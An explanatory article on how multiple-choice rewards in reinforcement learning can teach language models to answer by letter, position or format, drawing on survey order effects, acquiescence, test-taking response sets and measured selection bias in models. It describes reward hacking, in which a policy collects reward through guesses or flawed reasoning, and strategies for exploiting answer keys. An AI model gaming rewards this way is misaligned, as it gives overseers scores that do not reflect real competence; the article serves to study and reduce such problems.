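# How multiple-choice rewards can teach language models to answer by position and format

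## From a multiple-choice question to a training reward

Developers often finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model answers a question many times, a program scores the answers, and an optimisation step makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many of these questions are multiple choice, because a program can score them by comparing a single letter with an answer key. A correct letter earns the same reward whether the model worked out the answer, eliminated implausible options, favoured that letter or guessed. Training can therefore strengthen answering habits that have nothing to do with the subject of the question. Survey researchers and test designers have long studied such habits in people, including response-order effects, where the order of the options alone changes the answers, and acquiescence, a tendency to agree or say yes regardless of the statement.

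### One question and its reward

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with three billion parameters, on 10,178 medical exam questions. In one example from the paper, a 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has had burning on urination for a day, with no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. The model must choose the best treatment from (A) ampicillin, (B) ceftriaxone, (C) ciprofloxacin, (D) doxycycline, (E) nitrofurantoin and (F) none of the above. The correct letter is E. Test designers call the question text the stem, the correct option the key and the wrong options distractors. The training data contained only the questions and the correct letters, with no worked solutions.

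The model receives the question with a fixed instruction to reason inside one pair of tags, then answer inside another. It samples its words from probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A rollout is one complete sampled output, including the reasoning and the final answer. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over possible outputs.

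A few lines of code then score each rollout:

- −1 if the response does not have the required format;
- 0 if the format is valid but the letter is wrong;
- 1 if the format is valid and the letter matches the key.

Nothing else affects the reward. The code checks that the reasoning tags are there but ignores the text between them. For example, Zhang and colleagues reproduce a rollout for another question, about a man with acute chest pain, hypertension and asthma. The response recommends aspirin, clopidogrel and beta-blockers. It then rejects propranolol, a beta-blocker, because it "is not the best choice for this patient", and dismisses the other three distractors in the same words. It never mentions the asthma, which is the obvious reason not to give him propranolol. Its final answer is C, clopidogrel, which is correct, so the response gets the same reward as a flawless one.

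This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a fixed rule checks each answer and assigns the reward. The main alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), scores responses with a reward model, a second network that developers fit to human preferences. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a verifiable reward is often less noisy, but successes may be rare, and much of the difficulty lies in finding any. Multiple choice makes successes easier to find. A policy may attempt a hard competition problem many times without success, but one that picked letters at random would get the pregnancy question right one time in six.

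### From the reward to the update

A reward has to be compared with something before it can move the policy. Med-RLVR used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Many later projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without that network and scores each rollout against other rollouts for the same question. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give the formula. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

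$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

or in words, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage measures how much better or worse than its group a rollout scored, and it sets the direction and size of the update.

Suppose a policy produces eight rollouts for the pregnancy question, and the trainer uses GRPO with the Med-RLVR reward rule. The rollouts in this table are invented.

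| Rollout | Reasoning | Letter | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Identifies a bladder infection and a drug that suits this stage of pregnancy | E | 1 | +1.13 |
| 2 | Strikes off C and D as unsafe in pregnancy, then guesses | E | 1 | +1.13 |
| 3 | Restates the question and picks a letter | E | 1 | +1.13 |
| 4 | Sound until the last step, then chooses ampicillin | A | 0 | −0.38 |
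| 5 | Takes the infection for a kidney infection | B | 0 | −0.38 |
| 6 | Restates the question and picks a letter | A | 0 | −0.38 |
| 7 | Finds a fault with every drug | F | 0 | −0.38 |
| 8 | Names nitrofurantoin, but leaves out the answer tags | none | −1 | −1.89 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.66. A wrong letter earns a reward of zero, but its advantage is negative because the group's mean is above zero. Rollout 8 names the right drug but receives the lowest reward. If all eight rollouts had ended in E, every reward would equal the mean and the question would not change the policy.

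The update then raises the probability of the rollouts with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, as the version of the formula in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) shows, so the update does not pick out the good steps within a response. Each token of rollout 3, where the policy guessed, therefore gets the same advantage as each token of rollout 1, where it solved the problem. Rollout 3 received a spurious reward, which is a reward for a correct answer that came from flawed reasoning or a guess.

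Each such push is tiny, but training applies many of them. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone for 10,400 steps, each with 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. That makes about 5.3 million scored rollouts across all task types.

### What a letter can depend on

The reward is meant to track content, so the policy should pick E because option E is nitrofurantoin, the right drug. But nitrofurantoin's position as fifth in the list, its symbol "E", and the format of the list can also affect the choice.

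Position bias is a preference for a place in the list, regardless of which option is there. Label bias is a preference for an option symbol, wherever it appears. Together they make up selection bias. They are hard to tell apart on an ordinary exam paper because the fifth option is always E. Shuffling the drugs while keeping the letters in alphabetical order does not separate them either, because a drug that moves to the top of the list also becomes A. Leaving the drugs in place and reversing the letters, so that they run from F down to A, does separate them. A policy that prefers the letter E would now choose ceftriaxone, while a policy that prefers the fifth place would still choose nitrofurantoin.

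Much practical work only needs to cancel position bias and label bias, and shuffling the options is enough for that. To build preference data, DeepSeek-AI had a model compare pairs of responses, running each comparison four times and randomly assigning the responses to A and B. This evens out the effects of position and label together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the bias.

Reordering the options does not change a question's form, which includes the number of options, whether it asks for a yes or no, and whether the list ends in "none of the above". That last option changes the task, because a policy can justify choosing it (option F in the pregnancy question) only by rejecting all five drugs. In a yes/no question the label has a meaning of its own, so a habit of agreeing (acquiescence, in survey terms) and a preference for the symbol "yes" produce the same answers. Some stems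 make no sense without their options. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) includes a screening prompt for deciding which questions can become fill-in-the-blank items. The prompt excludes stems that ask which of the following is false, stems with no unique answer once the options are gone, and any list that includes "all of the above" or "none of the above", which rules out the pregnancy question because of its option F.

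### Why developers disagree about the format

Multiple-choice questions are used mainly because they are plentiful and easy to grade. RLVR was developed largely on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a final number or run a test. Most other subjects lack such a check but do have exams. Zhang and colleagues used medical questions because the multiple-choice format provides many verifiable labels across many fields. Teachers had already found the format convenient. *Creating, Automating, and Assessing Online Homework in Introductory Statistics and Mathematics Classes* (2015) notes that multiple choice leaves no ambiguity in a student's answer, but also that it allows guessing.

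Several large projects use multiple-choice rewards. The reinforcement-learning data for *DeepSeek-R1* included 22,000 multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology, physics and a few other subjects. Each question had four to eight options, and the model received a reward of 1 for matching the correct option and 0 otherwise. One training stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, drew about 55% of its data from science multiple choice. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists multiple-choice verifiers among the reward functions for training on charts, documents and other images. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reuses a released NVIDIA training blend in which multiple-choice answers must match set patterns.

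NVIDIA's developers saw consistent gains during that 55% stage, citing MMLU-Pro among other benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is also a multiple-choice test, which weakens its support for the format, because a higher score could come from more knowledge, better reasoning or better handling of option lists.

Other developers avoid training on multiple-choice questions. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, excluded multiple-choice and true/false questions from reinforcement learning because a model can reach the right answer to them through incorrect reasoning. They also removed any remaining question-answering prompt whose answer a model could guess within eight tries without reasoning first. Four-option questions would usually fail that test, since blind guessing succeeds at least once in eight independent tries about 90% of the time. ByteDance Seed (2025), in *Seed1.5-Thinking*, kept the questions but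 converted them into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer form to eliminate guessing. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes the same conversion for a set of school and science problems, done to reduce reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure.

One drawback of converting multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones is that the answers are harder to check. A policy may write 2¹⁹ where the reference answer is 524288, and the checker has to recognise that the two are equal. ByteDance used language models as verifiers for this. On 456 responses that the company chose because they were hard to judge, its simpler verifier agreed with human labels 82.7% of the time, and a version that reasons before deciding agreed 99.3% of the time. Removing the options therefore prevents rewards for lucky letter guesses, but it introduces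 some risk of misjudged answers and requires running a second model, while comparing letters avoids both problems.

Rewriting a multiple-choice question to remove its options also discards the distractors, and the new question may not mean quite the same thing. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, describe the field as divided and favour keeping the format. They argue that experts write distractors to catch particular misconceptions, so a good distractor draws out a specific error and lets the reward rule penalise it. They acknowledge that a policy can guess, or find the key by eliminating obviously wrong options, but they attribute these problems mainly to weak distractors. Both sides accept that the reward is sometimes wrong but disagree about whether better options can fix it, which is a question for training results.

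Some developers convert in the opposite direction, turning open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) wanted a checkable reward for tasks with no correct answer, such as creative writing. They took about 20,000 prompts from existing preference data, each with one preferred and one rejected response, put the two responses in random order, and rewarded the policy for naming the preferred one. This reward is easy to check, but the answer key records somebody's earlier preference, and random guessing earns the reward half the time. *OmniReasoner* (2026) turns open questions about long videos into four-option ones and tries to prevent models from answering by option length or without the video. The correct option may be neither the longest nor the shortest, and the developers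 discard questions that a model answers with high confidence without seeing the video.

### What an answer earns for a respondent, an examinee and a policy

Survey research on order effects and acquiescence is the oldest body of work on how a question's layout changes the answer, so it is a natural source of predictions about trained models. The comparison is limited because survey respondents and models in training are rewarded differently for their answers.

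When someone tells an interviewer how much they trust the courts, no one checks the answer against a key or rewards them for being correct. Opinion questions often have no correct answer. But respondents can save effort by choosing the first acceptable option and moving on, which survey researchers call satisficing.

An examinee's answers are also scored against a key. In the usual scheme, which *R Package moodlequizR* (2024) describes for online tests, the correct option earns 100% of the marks and the others earn nothing, though a teacher may allow partial credit. A wrong answer then scores the same as a blank, so a sensible examinee guesses when they don't know the answer. But the examinee already has this strategy before the test starts, and usually receives the marks only after it ends.

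Under the Med-RLVR rule, guessing has a larger advantage over not answering for a policy than for an examinee. On a six-option question, a random letter in the correct format earns one sixth of a point on average, while a response without the answer tags loses a whole point. After every batch, the reward changes which outputs the model produces next, and this doesn't require the model to want points. Saving effort doesn't affect the reward unless the developers include length in it, as the Kimi Team did with a bonus for shorter correct responses.

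A habit can therefore persist in a survey for reasons that do not exist in RLVR. A survey respondent who always picks the first option finishes sooner whatever the question, but a policy that always answers A earns the accuracy reward only on questions where A is the keyed answer.

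## Order effects and acquiescence in human surveys and tests

Survey researchers measure response-order effects with split-ballot experiments. They divide a sample at random, ask each group the same question with the options in a different order, and compare the answers. Suppose 60% choose unemployment over crime as the country's bigger problem when the interviewer reads unemployment first, and 64% choose it when the interviewer reads it second. If that gap is too large to be chance, the order caused it. Researchers can tell this without knowing which problem is really bigger. A shift towards early options is a primacy effect, and a shift towards late ones is a recency effect.

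The comparison gives only the net effect on a group. It can't identify the people who would have changed their answers, and opposite habits can cancel out. If 5% of respondents in each group always took the first option and another 5% always took the last, the two groups would produce the same percentages.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many split-ballot experiments in American surveys between 1971 and 1980 and reported them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Across their work and that of others, some questions showed primacy, some showed recency and many showed no order effect. *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann, 1992) still described the findings as apparently inconsistent. Much of the inconsistency disappears when the experiments are separated by whether people read or heard the options.

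### Satisficing theory

Jon Krosnick, a political psychologist, set out the best-known explanation of these effects in 1991. To answer carefully, a respondent has to interpret the question, search memory for relevant information, combine that information into a judgement, and match the judgement to one of the options. Respondents who satisfice, a term Krosnick took from the economist Herbert Simon, skip some of these steps or do them less thoroughly.

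Order effects come from a mild form of satisficing, which Krosnick called weak satisficing. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues explain in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (2007) that the respondent still goes through all four steps of answering, but looks mainly for reasons to accept the option they are considering and stops once one seems good enough. Whichever option gets the most thought first therefore has an advantage.

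People who settle for the first acceptable answer usually choose an option near the top of a printed list. Early options also set the standard for judging later ones, and thoughts about them interfere with considering the options at the bottom. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the second option interrupts thinking about the first, while the last is followed by a pause and is the freshest in memory. The same shortcut should therefore produce primacy in lists people read and recency in lists they hear.

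The theory also predicts that satisficing increases with the difficulty of the question and decreases with the respondent's ability and motivation. These factors should interact, so that a convoluted question affects someone with weak verbal skills much more than someone with strong ones.

### Lists that people read

Krosnick had already tested an earlier version of these ideas with the sociologist Duane Alwin. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) used the 1984 General Social Survey, a face-to-face survey of American adults. Interviewers handed each respondent a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked for the three most desirable. Two thirds of the sample saw the standard order and one third saw the reverse. Excluding people with incomplete answers left 905 respondents in the first group and 446 in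 the second.

| Quality | Place in standard list | Place in reversed list | Chosen in standard order | Chosen in reversed order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has good manners | 1 | 13 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3 | 11 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Acts like a boy or like a girl | 7 | 7 | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 3 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 1 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

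Honesty ranked first in both groups, so order did not override a strong preference, but it did move good manners from fifth place to eleventh. Most of the effect came from whether an item was among the first three or last three on the card. "Is responsible" moved from tenth to fourth on the card and was not chosen more often.

Respondents also named the three least important qualities, and order made almost no difference to those choices. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that by then people knew the list better and had fewer options left to consider. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

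To see who was affected, Krosnick and Alwin compared people who had at most a high-school education and low vocabulary scores with people who had some college education and high scores. Of the six qualities at the ends of the list, all six showed significant order effects in the first group, but only one did in the second. Unequal sample sizes explain part of that difference, though four of the six effects were also substantially larger in the first group. Assignment was also not fully random, and the people who saw the standard order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was.

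In a statistical model of the answers, one underlying dimension ran from valuing self-direction to valuing conformity, and each quality was related to it in the same way under both orders. But the dimension's correlation with income also differed, at −0.27 in the standard order and −0.46 in the reversed one, though this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Shuffling the list for every respondent would stop any quality from gaining an overall advantage from its position. But Krosnick and Alwin point out that each person's answer would still be distorted, and the bias would become random error.

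### Ballot papers

Ballots also list options, and California law has required the order of candidates to be randomised since 1975. Before each statewide election, officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random, and the drawn order of letters determines the order of the candidates in the first of 80 districts. In each following district, the name at the top moves to the bottom. This rotation is a form of counterbalancing, in which every option appears about equally often in every position.

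*Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) covers 473 candidates in elections from 1978 to 2002. The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, from being listed first rather than anywhere else.

| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
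| Green | 0.56 | 3.15 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

The two major-party figures for general elections have standard errors of about half a point, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a gain of up to roughly one point. The gains for minor parties are small in absolute terms but large relative to the few votes those parties receive. Ho and Imai explain the pattern by the effort it takes to find out about each candidate. In a general election, most voters get the information they want from the party label. In a primary, all of a party's candidates have the same label, so voters have less information and being listed first has a larger effect. Ho and Imai estimate that order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primaries.

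Their reanalysis of the 2000 presidential election shows that rotating ballot order can still produce misleading estimates. An earlier study had found that George W. Bush did about 9.5 points better in California districts where he was listed first than in those where he was listed last. Ho and Imai plotted the share of registered Republicans against Bush's ballot position and got almost the same pattern, even though ballot order can't have changed registrations made before the election. The state draws one random order per election and rotates it through districts numbered from north to south, and in 2000 Bush happened to be listed first in Republican areas. Comparing first place with all the other places, instead of only last place, reduced the estimate to about one point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

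*Alphabet Soup*, a later study by Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), covers 29,076 Californian local elections without party labels, held between 1995 and 2021 for offices ranging from water boards to mayor. Candidates listed first received 33% of the vote on average and the others 22.9%, but most of this gap arises because first-placed candidates are concentrated in small races, where the average share is higher. In a two-person race half the candidates are listed first and the average share is 50%, while in a ten-person race only a tenth are first and the average share is 10%. After adjusting for the number of candidates, Freeder and colleagues estimate that being listed first adds 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the probability of winning.

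The effects were largest for little-known offices such as treasurer and clerk, and not significant for mayors. This fits the idea that people rely on position when they know little about the options. Local elections held alongside a presidential contest attract more voters who know little about local candidates. The effect was slightly larger in these elections than in those held separately (1.5 points against 1.1), but the difference could be due to chance.

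### Questions that people hear

In the largest test of the prediction for spoken questions, Holbrook and colleagues pooled 548 split-ballot experiments from 149 Gallup telephone surveys conducted between 1995 and 2000. Each question had two options, such as whether President Clinton was trustworthy or dangerous, and the average sample was 853 people. For each experiment, they subtracted the percentage choosing an option when it came first from the percentage choosing it when it came last, so a positive number means recency.

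About 19% of the experiments showed a significant recency effect, and fewer than 2% showed a significant primacy effect. On average, an option gained 2.2 points from coming last. The theory predicts this direction, but the average is far below the 17-point shift for honesty on the printed card. Reading versus hearing may not be the only reason for the difference, because the card had 13 options and the telephone questions had two.

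Several of the theory's other predictions also held. Recency was stronger when the options were full sentences than when they were single words. It increased by roughly one point for every 30 questions the respondent had already answered, which fits declining motivation. It also shrank with education, averaging 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.6 among those who had finished it but not gone to college, and 0.6 among those with some college education.

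Holbrook and colleagues also found the predicted interaction between difficulty and ability. They built an index of how hard each question was to understand, using the number of sentences, sentence length and word length. Moving from the bottom to the top of the index was associated with an extra 28 points of recency in the least educated group, 21 points in the middle group and about one point in the most educated. The real questions did not cover that whole range, so the useful comparison is between the groups.

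Order effects were no stronger among people aged 65 and over, averaging 2.1 points against 2.2 for younger people, although the decline of working memory in old age had led to the prediction that they would be. An earlier reanalysis of Schuman and Presser's experiments had found stronger effects among older people. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that education explains that earlier difference, because in the 1970s older Americans had much less schooling than younger ones, and the gap has since narrowed. They also found, however, that difficult wording affected older people more.

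The effect of question structure is harder to interpret. Some questions seem complete before the options arrive, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" These showed about 1.5 points less recency than questions whose wording signals that options will follow, such as those beginning "Which of the following". The researchers had expected this, because a listener may form an opinion during the pause and then accept the first option that matches it. But less recency doesn't necessarily mean more careful answers, since some people may have favoured the first option and others the last, leaving little net effect. Recordings of 71 interviews offer limited support for the researchers' explanation. Interviewers paused for 0.38 seconds after the opening sentence of such a question and 0.32 seconds between the two options of a question asked in a single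 sentence, a marginally significant difference.

All the measured question features together accounted for 17% of the variation in order effects between experiments. Satisficing theory is therefore a good guide to the direction of the effect and the groups most at risk, but not to the size of the effect on any particular question.

### Acquiescence

A single agree/disagree question cannot reveal a habit of agreeing, because a person who agrees that the courts are too lenient may believe it. Researchers therefore compare answers to a statement with answers to its reverse. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, about 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In another group, about 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. The groups were random samples of the same population, so the two percentages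 should add up to no more than 100, apart from chance variation, but they add up to 117. Across many such comparisons, acquiescence adds around ten percentage points to agreement.

Reversed statements can also correct for the habit. Suppose answers run from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). A person with true opinion θ and a tendency to agree of size a gives the answer x₁ to a statement and x₂ to its reverse:

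$$x_1 = \theta + a, \qquad x_2 = -\theta + a$$

Half the difference between the answers gives the opinion, and half their sum gives the tendency to agree:

$$\theta = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2}, \qquad a = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}$$

Someone who answers +2 to "I finish what I start" and +1 to "I often leave things unfinished" would score 0.5 on persistence and 1.5 on acquiescence. A balanced scale applies the same idea to a whole questionnaire. Half its items are true-keyed, so agreement counts towards the trait, and half are false-keyed, so agreement counts against it. The method assumes that the two statements are real opposites and that people are equally inclined to agree with both, though neither is guaranteed. For example, a person can sensibly disagree with both "the courts are too harsh" and "the courts are too lenient".

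Uncorrected acquiescence can distort correlations as well as average scores. In *True or False*, Primi and colleagues gave students personality-type questionnaires in which every scale had three true-keyed and three false-keyed items, then compared the scores with results on a standardised test of language and mathematics. Scales made only from the false-keyed items correlated almost twice as strongly with achievement as those made only from the true-keyed items. After they corrected for acquiescence, the two kinds of scale gave more similar results.

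One would expect this if weaker students agree more often. Agreeing inflates their scores on true-keyed items, which hides part of the link with achievement, and lowers their scores on false-keyed items, which exaggerates the link. The larger correlation would then be partly an artefact too, and a balanced scale would give the fairest estimate.

Researchers disagree about why people acquiesce. One explanation is that people agree out of politeness, especially when the interviewer seems to have higher status. Another is satisficing, in which people look first for reasons a statement might be true and stop before they reach the reasons against it. A third treats acquiescence as a stable trait, which implies that the same people should agree too much on every topic and every occasion. People with less education tend to acquiesce more, but this fits both deference and difficulty with the task.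 Comparing interviews with self-completed forms is more informative, because people filling in a form have no interviewer to be polite to. All three explanations could be partly right.

Many survey methodologists avoid acquiescence by replacing agree/disagree items with forced choices. Instead of asking whether people agree that individuals are to blame for crime, the interviewer asks whether individuals or social conditions are more to blame, which leaves no statement to agree with. The order of the options can affect answers, however, and Holbrook and colleagues' 548 experiments all used two-option questions of this general kind. Forced choice is still usually worthwhile, because an average order effect of two points is much smaller than a typical acquiescence effect, and a researcher can cancel it across the sample by reversing the options for half the respondents.

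### Tests with an answer key

Examinees are a closer parallel than survey respondents to a policy in RLVR, because their answers are also scored against a key. In the 1940s, the psychologist Lee Cronbach described examinees' answering habits and called them response sets. The encyclopedia entry *Response Sets* reports that he defined a response set as a habit or temporary disposition that makes a person answer differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form. A test's instructions may produce a temporary response set, such as a tendency to put speed before accuracy, or the examinee may already have one, such as a tendency to agree.

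On a true-false test, a habit of answering "true" when unsure raises a student's score only if most of the statements are true. A student who knows the answer to 60% of the statements and marks 70% of the rest "true" scores 88% on the true statements (60 plus 70% of 40) and 72% on the false ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, the total is 80%, the same as the student would average by tossing a coin when unsure. If three quarters of the statements are true, the total rises to 84%.

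Even on an evenly split test, the habit makes true statements less useful than false ones for separating students who know the material from students who don't. A student who knew nothing but had the same preference would get 70% of the true statements right and only 30% of the false ones. Knight (1972), in *Manipulating Response Set in the True-False Test*, judged that careful item writing, argument and research could answer most criticisms of the true-false format, but that response sets remained a limitation.

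In multiple-choice tests, the corresponding habit is a preference for middle positions. *Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2003) found it in both question writers and examinees. With a single isolated question, writers tended to put the correct answer in the middle and examinees tended to look for it there, favoring middle positions over end positions by up to three or four to one.

The preference is much weaker in real tests, where examinees also spread their answers across the letters. Attali and Bar-Hillel measured it there using wrong answers, because the test maker chooses where the correct ones go. In a typical four-option test, about 55% of wrong answers fell in the two middle positions, compared with 50% for an even spread. This small excess still made questions with a correct answer in the middle easier and worse at separating strong students from weak ones. The same happens with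 true statements when unsure students favour "true".

This middle preference doesn't fit the idea that people simply take the first acceptable option they read. An examinee who doesn't know the answer is guessing where someone else put it, and guessing the middle is sensible if writers do favour the middle. The task evidently matters as much as the layout. Bar-Hillel (2015), in *Position Effects in Choice from Simultaneous Displays*, notes that dishes on a restaurant menu benefit from being at either end of the list. The ratios above may also make the evidence on tests look more settled than it is. Lions, Dartnell and colleagues (2023), in *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items*, call the research inconclusive and suggest that there have been too few large-sample experiments in real tests.

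Test makers know that question writers tend to put the correct answer in the middle positions, so many balance the key, making each letter correct about equally often. At the time of Attali and Bar-Hillel's research, Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation had unwritten rules for a section of 25 four-option questions. Each letter had to be correct between four and nine times, no letter could be correct more than three times in a row, and no letter could go unused for about half the section. Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002), in *Seek Whence*, calculated that only about 17% of randomly generated keys would pass these rules and a further rule requiring a few short runs of the same letter.

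They found signs of the same practice in ten published versions of the SAT, the American college admissions test. On five-option questions, the correct letter matched that of the previous question 16% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. No letter was correct more than three times in a row.

Bar-Hillel and Attali propose the Underdog strategy for exploiting a balanced answer key. Examinees answer every question they can, count how often each letter has come up, and give the least common letter as the answer to all the remaining questions. In simulations, these guesses were correct 26% of the time for a student who knew half the answers and 32% for one who knew nine tenths, compared with about 20% for blind guessing. The strategy added 10 to 16 points to the SAT verbal score, even though the test then deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer so that blind guessing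 would gain nothing on average.

These examinees were simulated, and the study does not show that real ones did this. Bar-Hillel and Attali found no mention of the trick in test-taking guides. Someone who takes an exam once and sees only a total score weeks later has little chance of discovering it by trial and error.

They recommend placing the correct answers at random. With k options, every way of guessing then succeeds with probability 1/k, whether the examinee varies the letters, follows the Underdog strategy or answers C every time. Position habits therefore neither raise nor lower the expected score from guessing. The Israeli institute stopped balancing its keys and began randomising them in 1999.

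## The letter and position preferences a model has before reward training

Placing correct answers at random gives every guessing habit the same expected score, but it doesn't remove the model's existing habits. By the time reinforcement learning begins, a language model has learned from a large amount of text and usually prefers some letters or positions to others. These preferences matter because the model learns from its own samples. If it prefers A, it will guess A more often, and some of those guesses will earn a reward.

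### Moving the correct answer

A simple way to reveal such a preference is to put the correct option in the same position in every question and see whether accuracy changes. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, using MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of the models they tested.

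| Model | Original order | Key always A | Key always B | Key always C | Key always D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-Instruct-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

A model that responded only to content would score the same in every column. In the original order, Llama-30B was 14 points behind GPT-3.5-turbo, but when every correct answer was at A, it was three points ahead.

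Zheng and colleagues found that selection bias was common across 20 models and three benchmarks, but its direction varied. Llama-30B favoured A and B on all three benchmarks, while GPT-3.5-turbo favoured C and B. Llama models of different sizes favoured different letters despite having the same training data, so the frequency of each letter in that data can't fully explain the bias.

Zheng and colleagues measured selection bias by grouping questions by the letter of the correct answer and calculating the share the model got right in each group. Their measure is the standard deviation of these shares. Counting how often a model picks each letter is a poor measure when the answer key is uneven, because an accurate model will answer B about half the time if B is correct in half the questions.

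### Letters or places

The results in the table above could reflect label bias, position bias or both, and other studies have the same ambiguity. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions about research papers chose D, which was also the last option, on 22 of 50 questions. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoided D, but that its method couldn't show whether the letter or the position was responsible.

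Zheng and colleagues tried two changes to separate letter preference from position preference. They first scrambled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C and a letter no longer indicated a position. They then removed the letters and had the model select the text of an option. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, their measure of bias was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with scrambled letters and 1.0 with none. They concluded that selection bias comes mainly from the letters.

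This summary fits most of their results, but not every model. Without letters, little bias remained in Llama-13B, while Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still had a lot. In Llama-2-70B the bias rose slightly on two of the three benchmarks, perhaps because a letter preference and a position preference had partly cancelled each other out. Removing the letters also changes the task. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues had to compare how probable each option's full text was, adjusted for its length, and this usually lowered accuracy.

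One explanation for label bias is that the tokens for the answer letters may not be equally probable to begin with. "A", for example, is more common in English text than "D". *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) investigates this explanation on MMLU and describes a prompt that avoids the problem. The experimenter writes each candidate answer into the prompt in turn and compares how probable the same follow-up word is after each one, so differences between the letters' probabilities don't affect the comparison. But the frequency of letters in English doesn't explain why GPT-3.5-turbo favoured C, or why models from one family differed.

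A letter preference could affect the answer after the model has settled on an option. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify the winning option from the internal activations of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. Immediately after the last option, the classifiers could identify the winning option's place in the list, but they could identify its letter only later, close to the point where the model answers. To check that these were different signals, Wong and colleagues randomly reassigned the letters without moving the option texts. At the end of the list, the classifiers still found the winning text but not its new letter, while close to the answer they found the new letter but not the text.

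Choosing an option and producing its letter therefore seem to be partly separate steps in these two small models. Wong and colleagues studied how the models find the letter but did not measure letter preferences, so their results don't show which step introduces the bias.

### Estimating the answer prior and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues developed a correction called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It treats the probability of each letter as the product of two quantities. One is the answer prior, the distribution over letters that a model would give if it knew nothing about the question. The other is the content belief, which is how probable the model finds each option regardless of its letter:

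$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option at that letter})$$

The products must be rescaled to add up to 1. In this invented example, the model has a preference for A, but its content belief favours the option at B.

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer prior | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Content belief | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
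| Product | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Observed probability (product ÷ 0.26) | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Observed probability ÷ prior | 1.15 | 1.54 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Corrected probability (rescaled) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The model answers A with a probability of about 0.46. Dividing by the prior recovers the content belief, and the answer changes to B.

The model answers A here because its prior favours A over B by two to one, while its content belief favours B over A by only four to three. If the content belief had been 0.10 for A and 0.60 for B, the model would have answered B despite its preference for A. A letter preference therefore changes answers mainly when the model is unsure. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found that the answers PriDe changed were usually ones in which the model had little confidence, and that the new answer had typically been its second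 choice.

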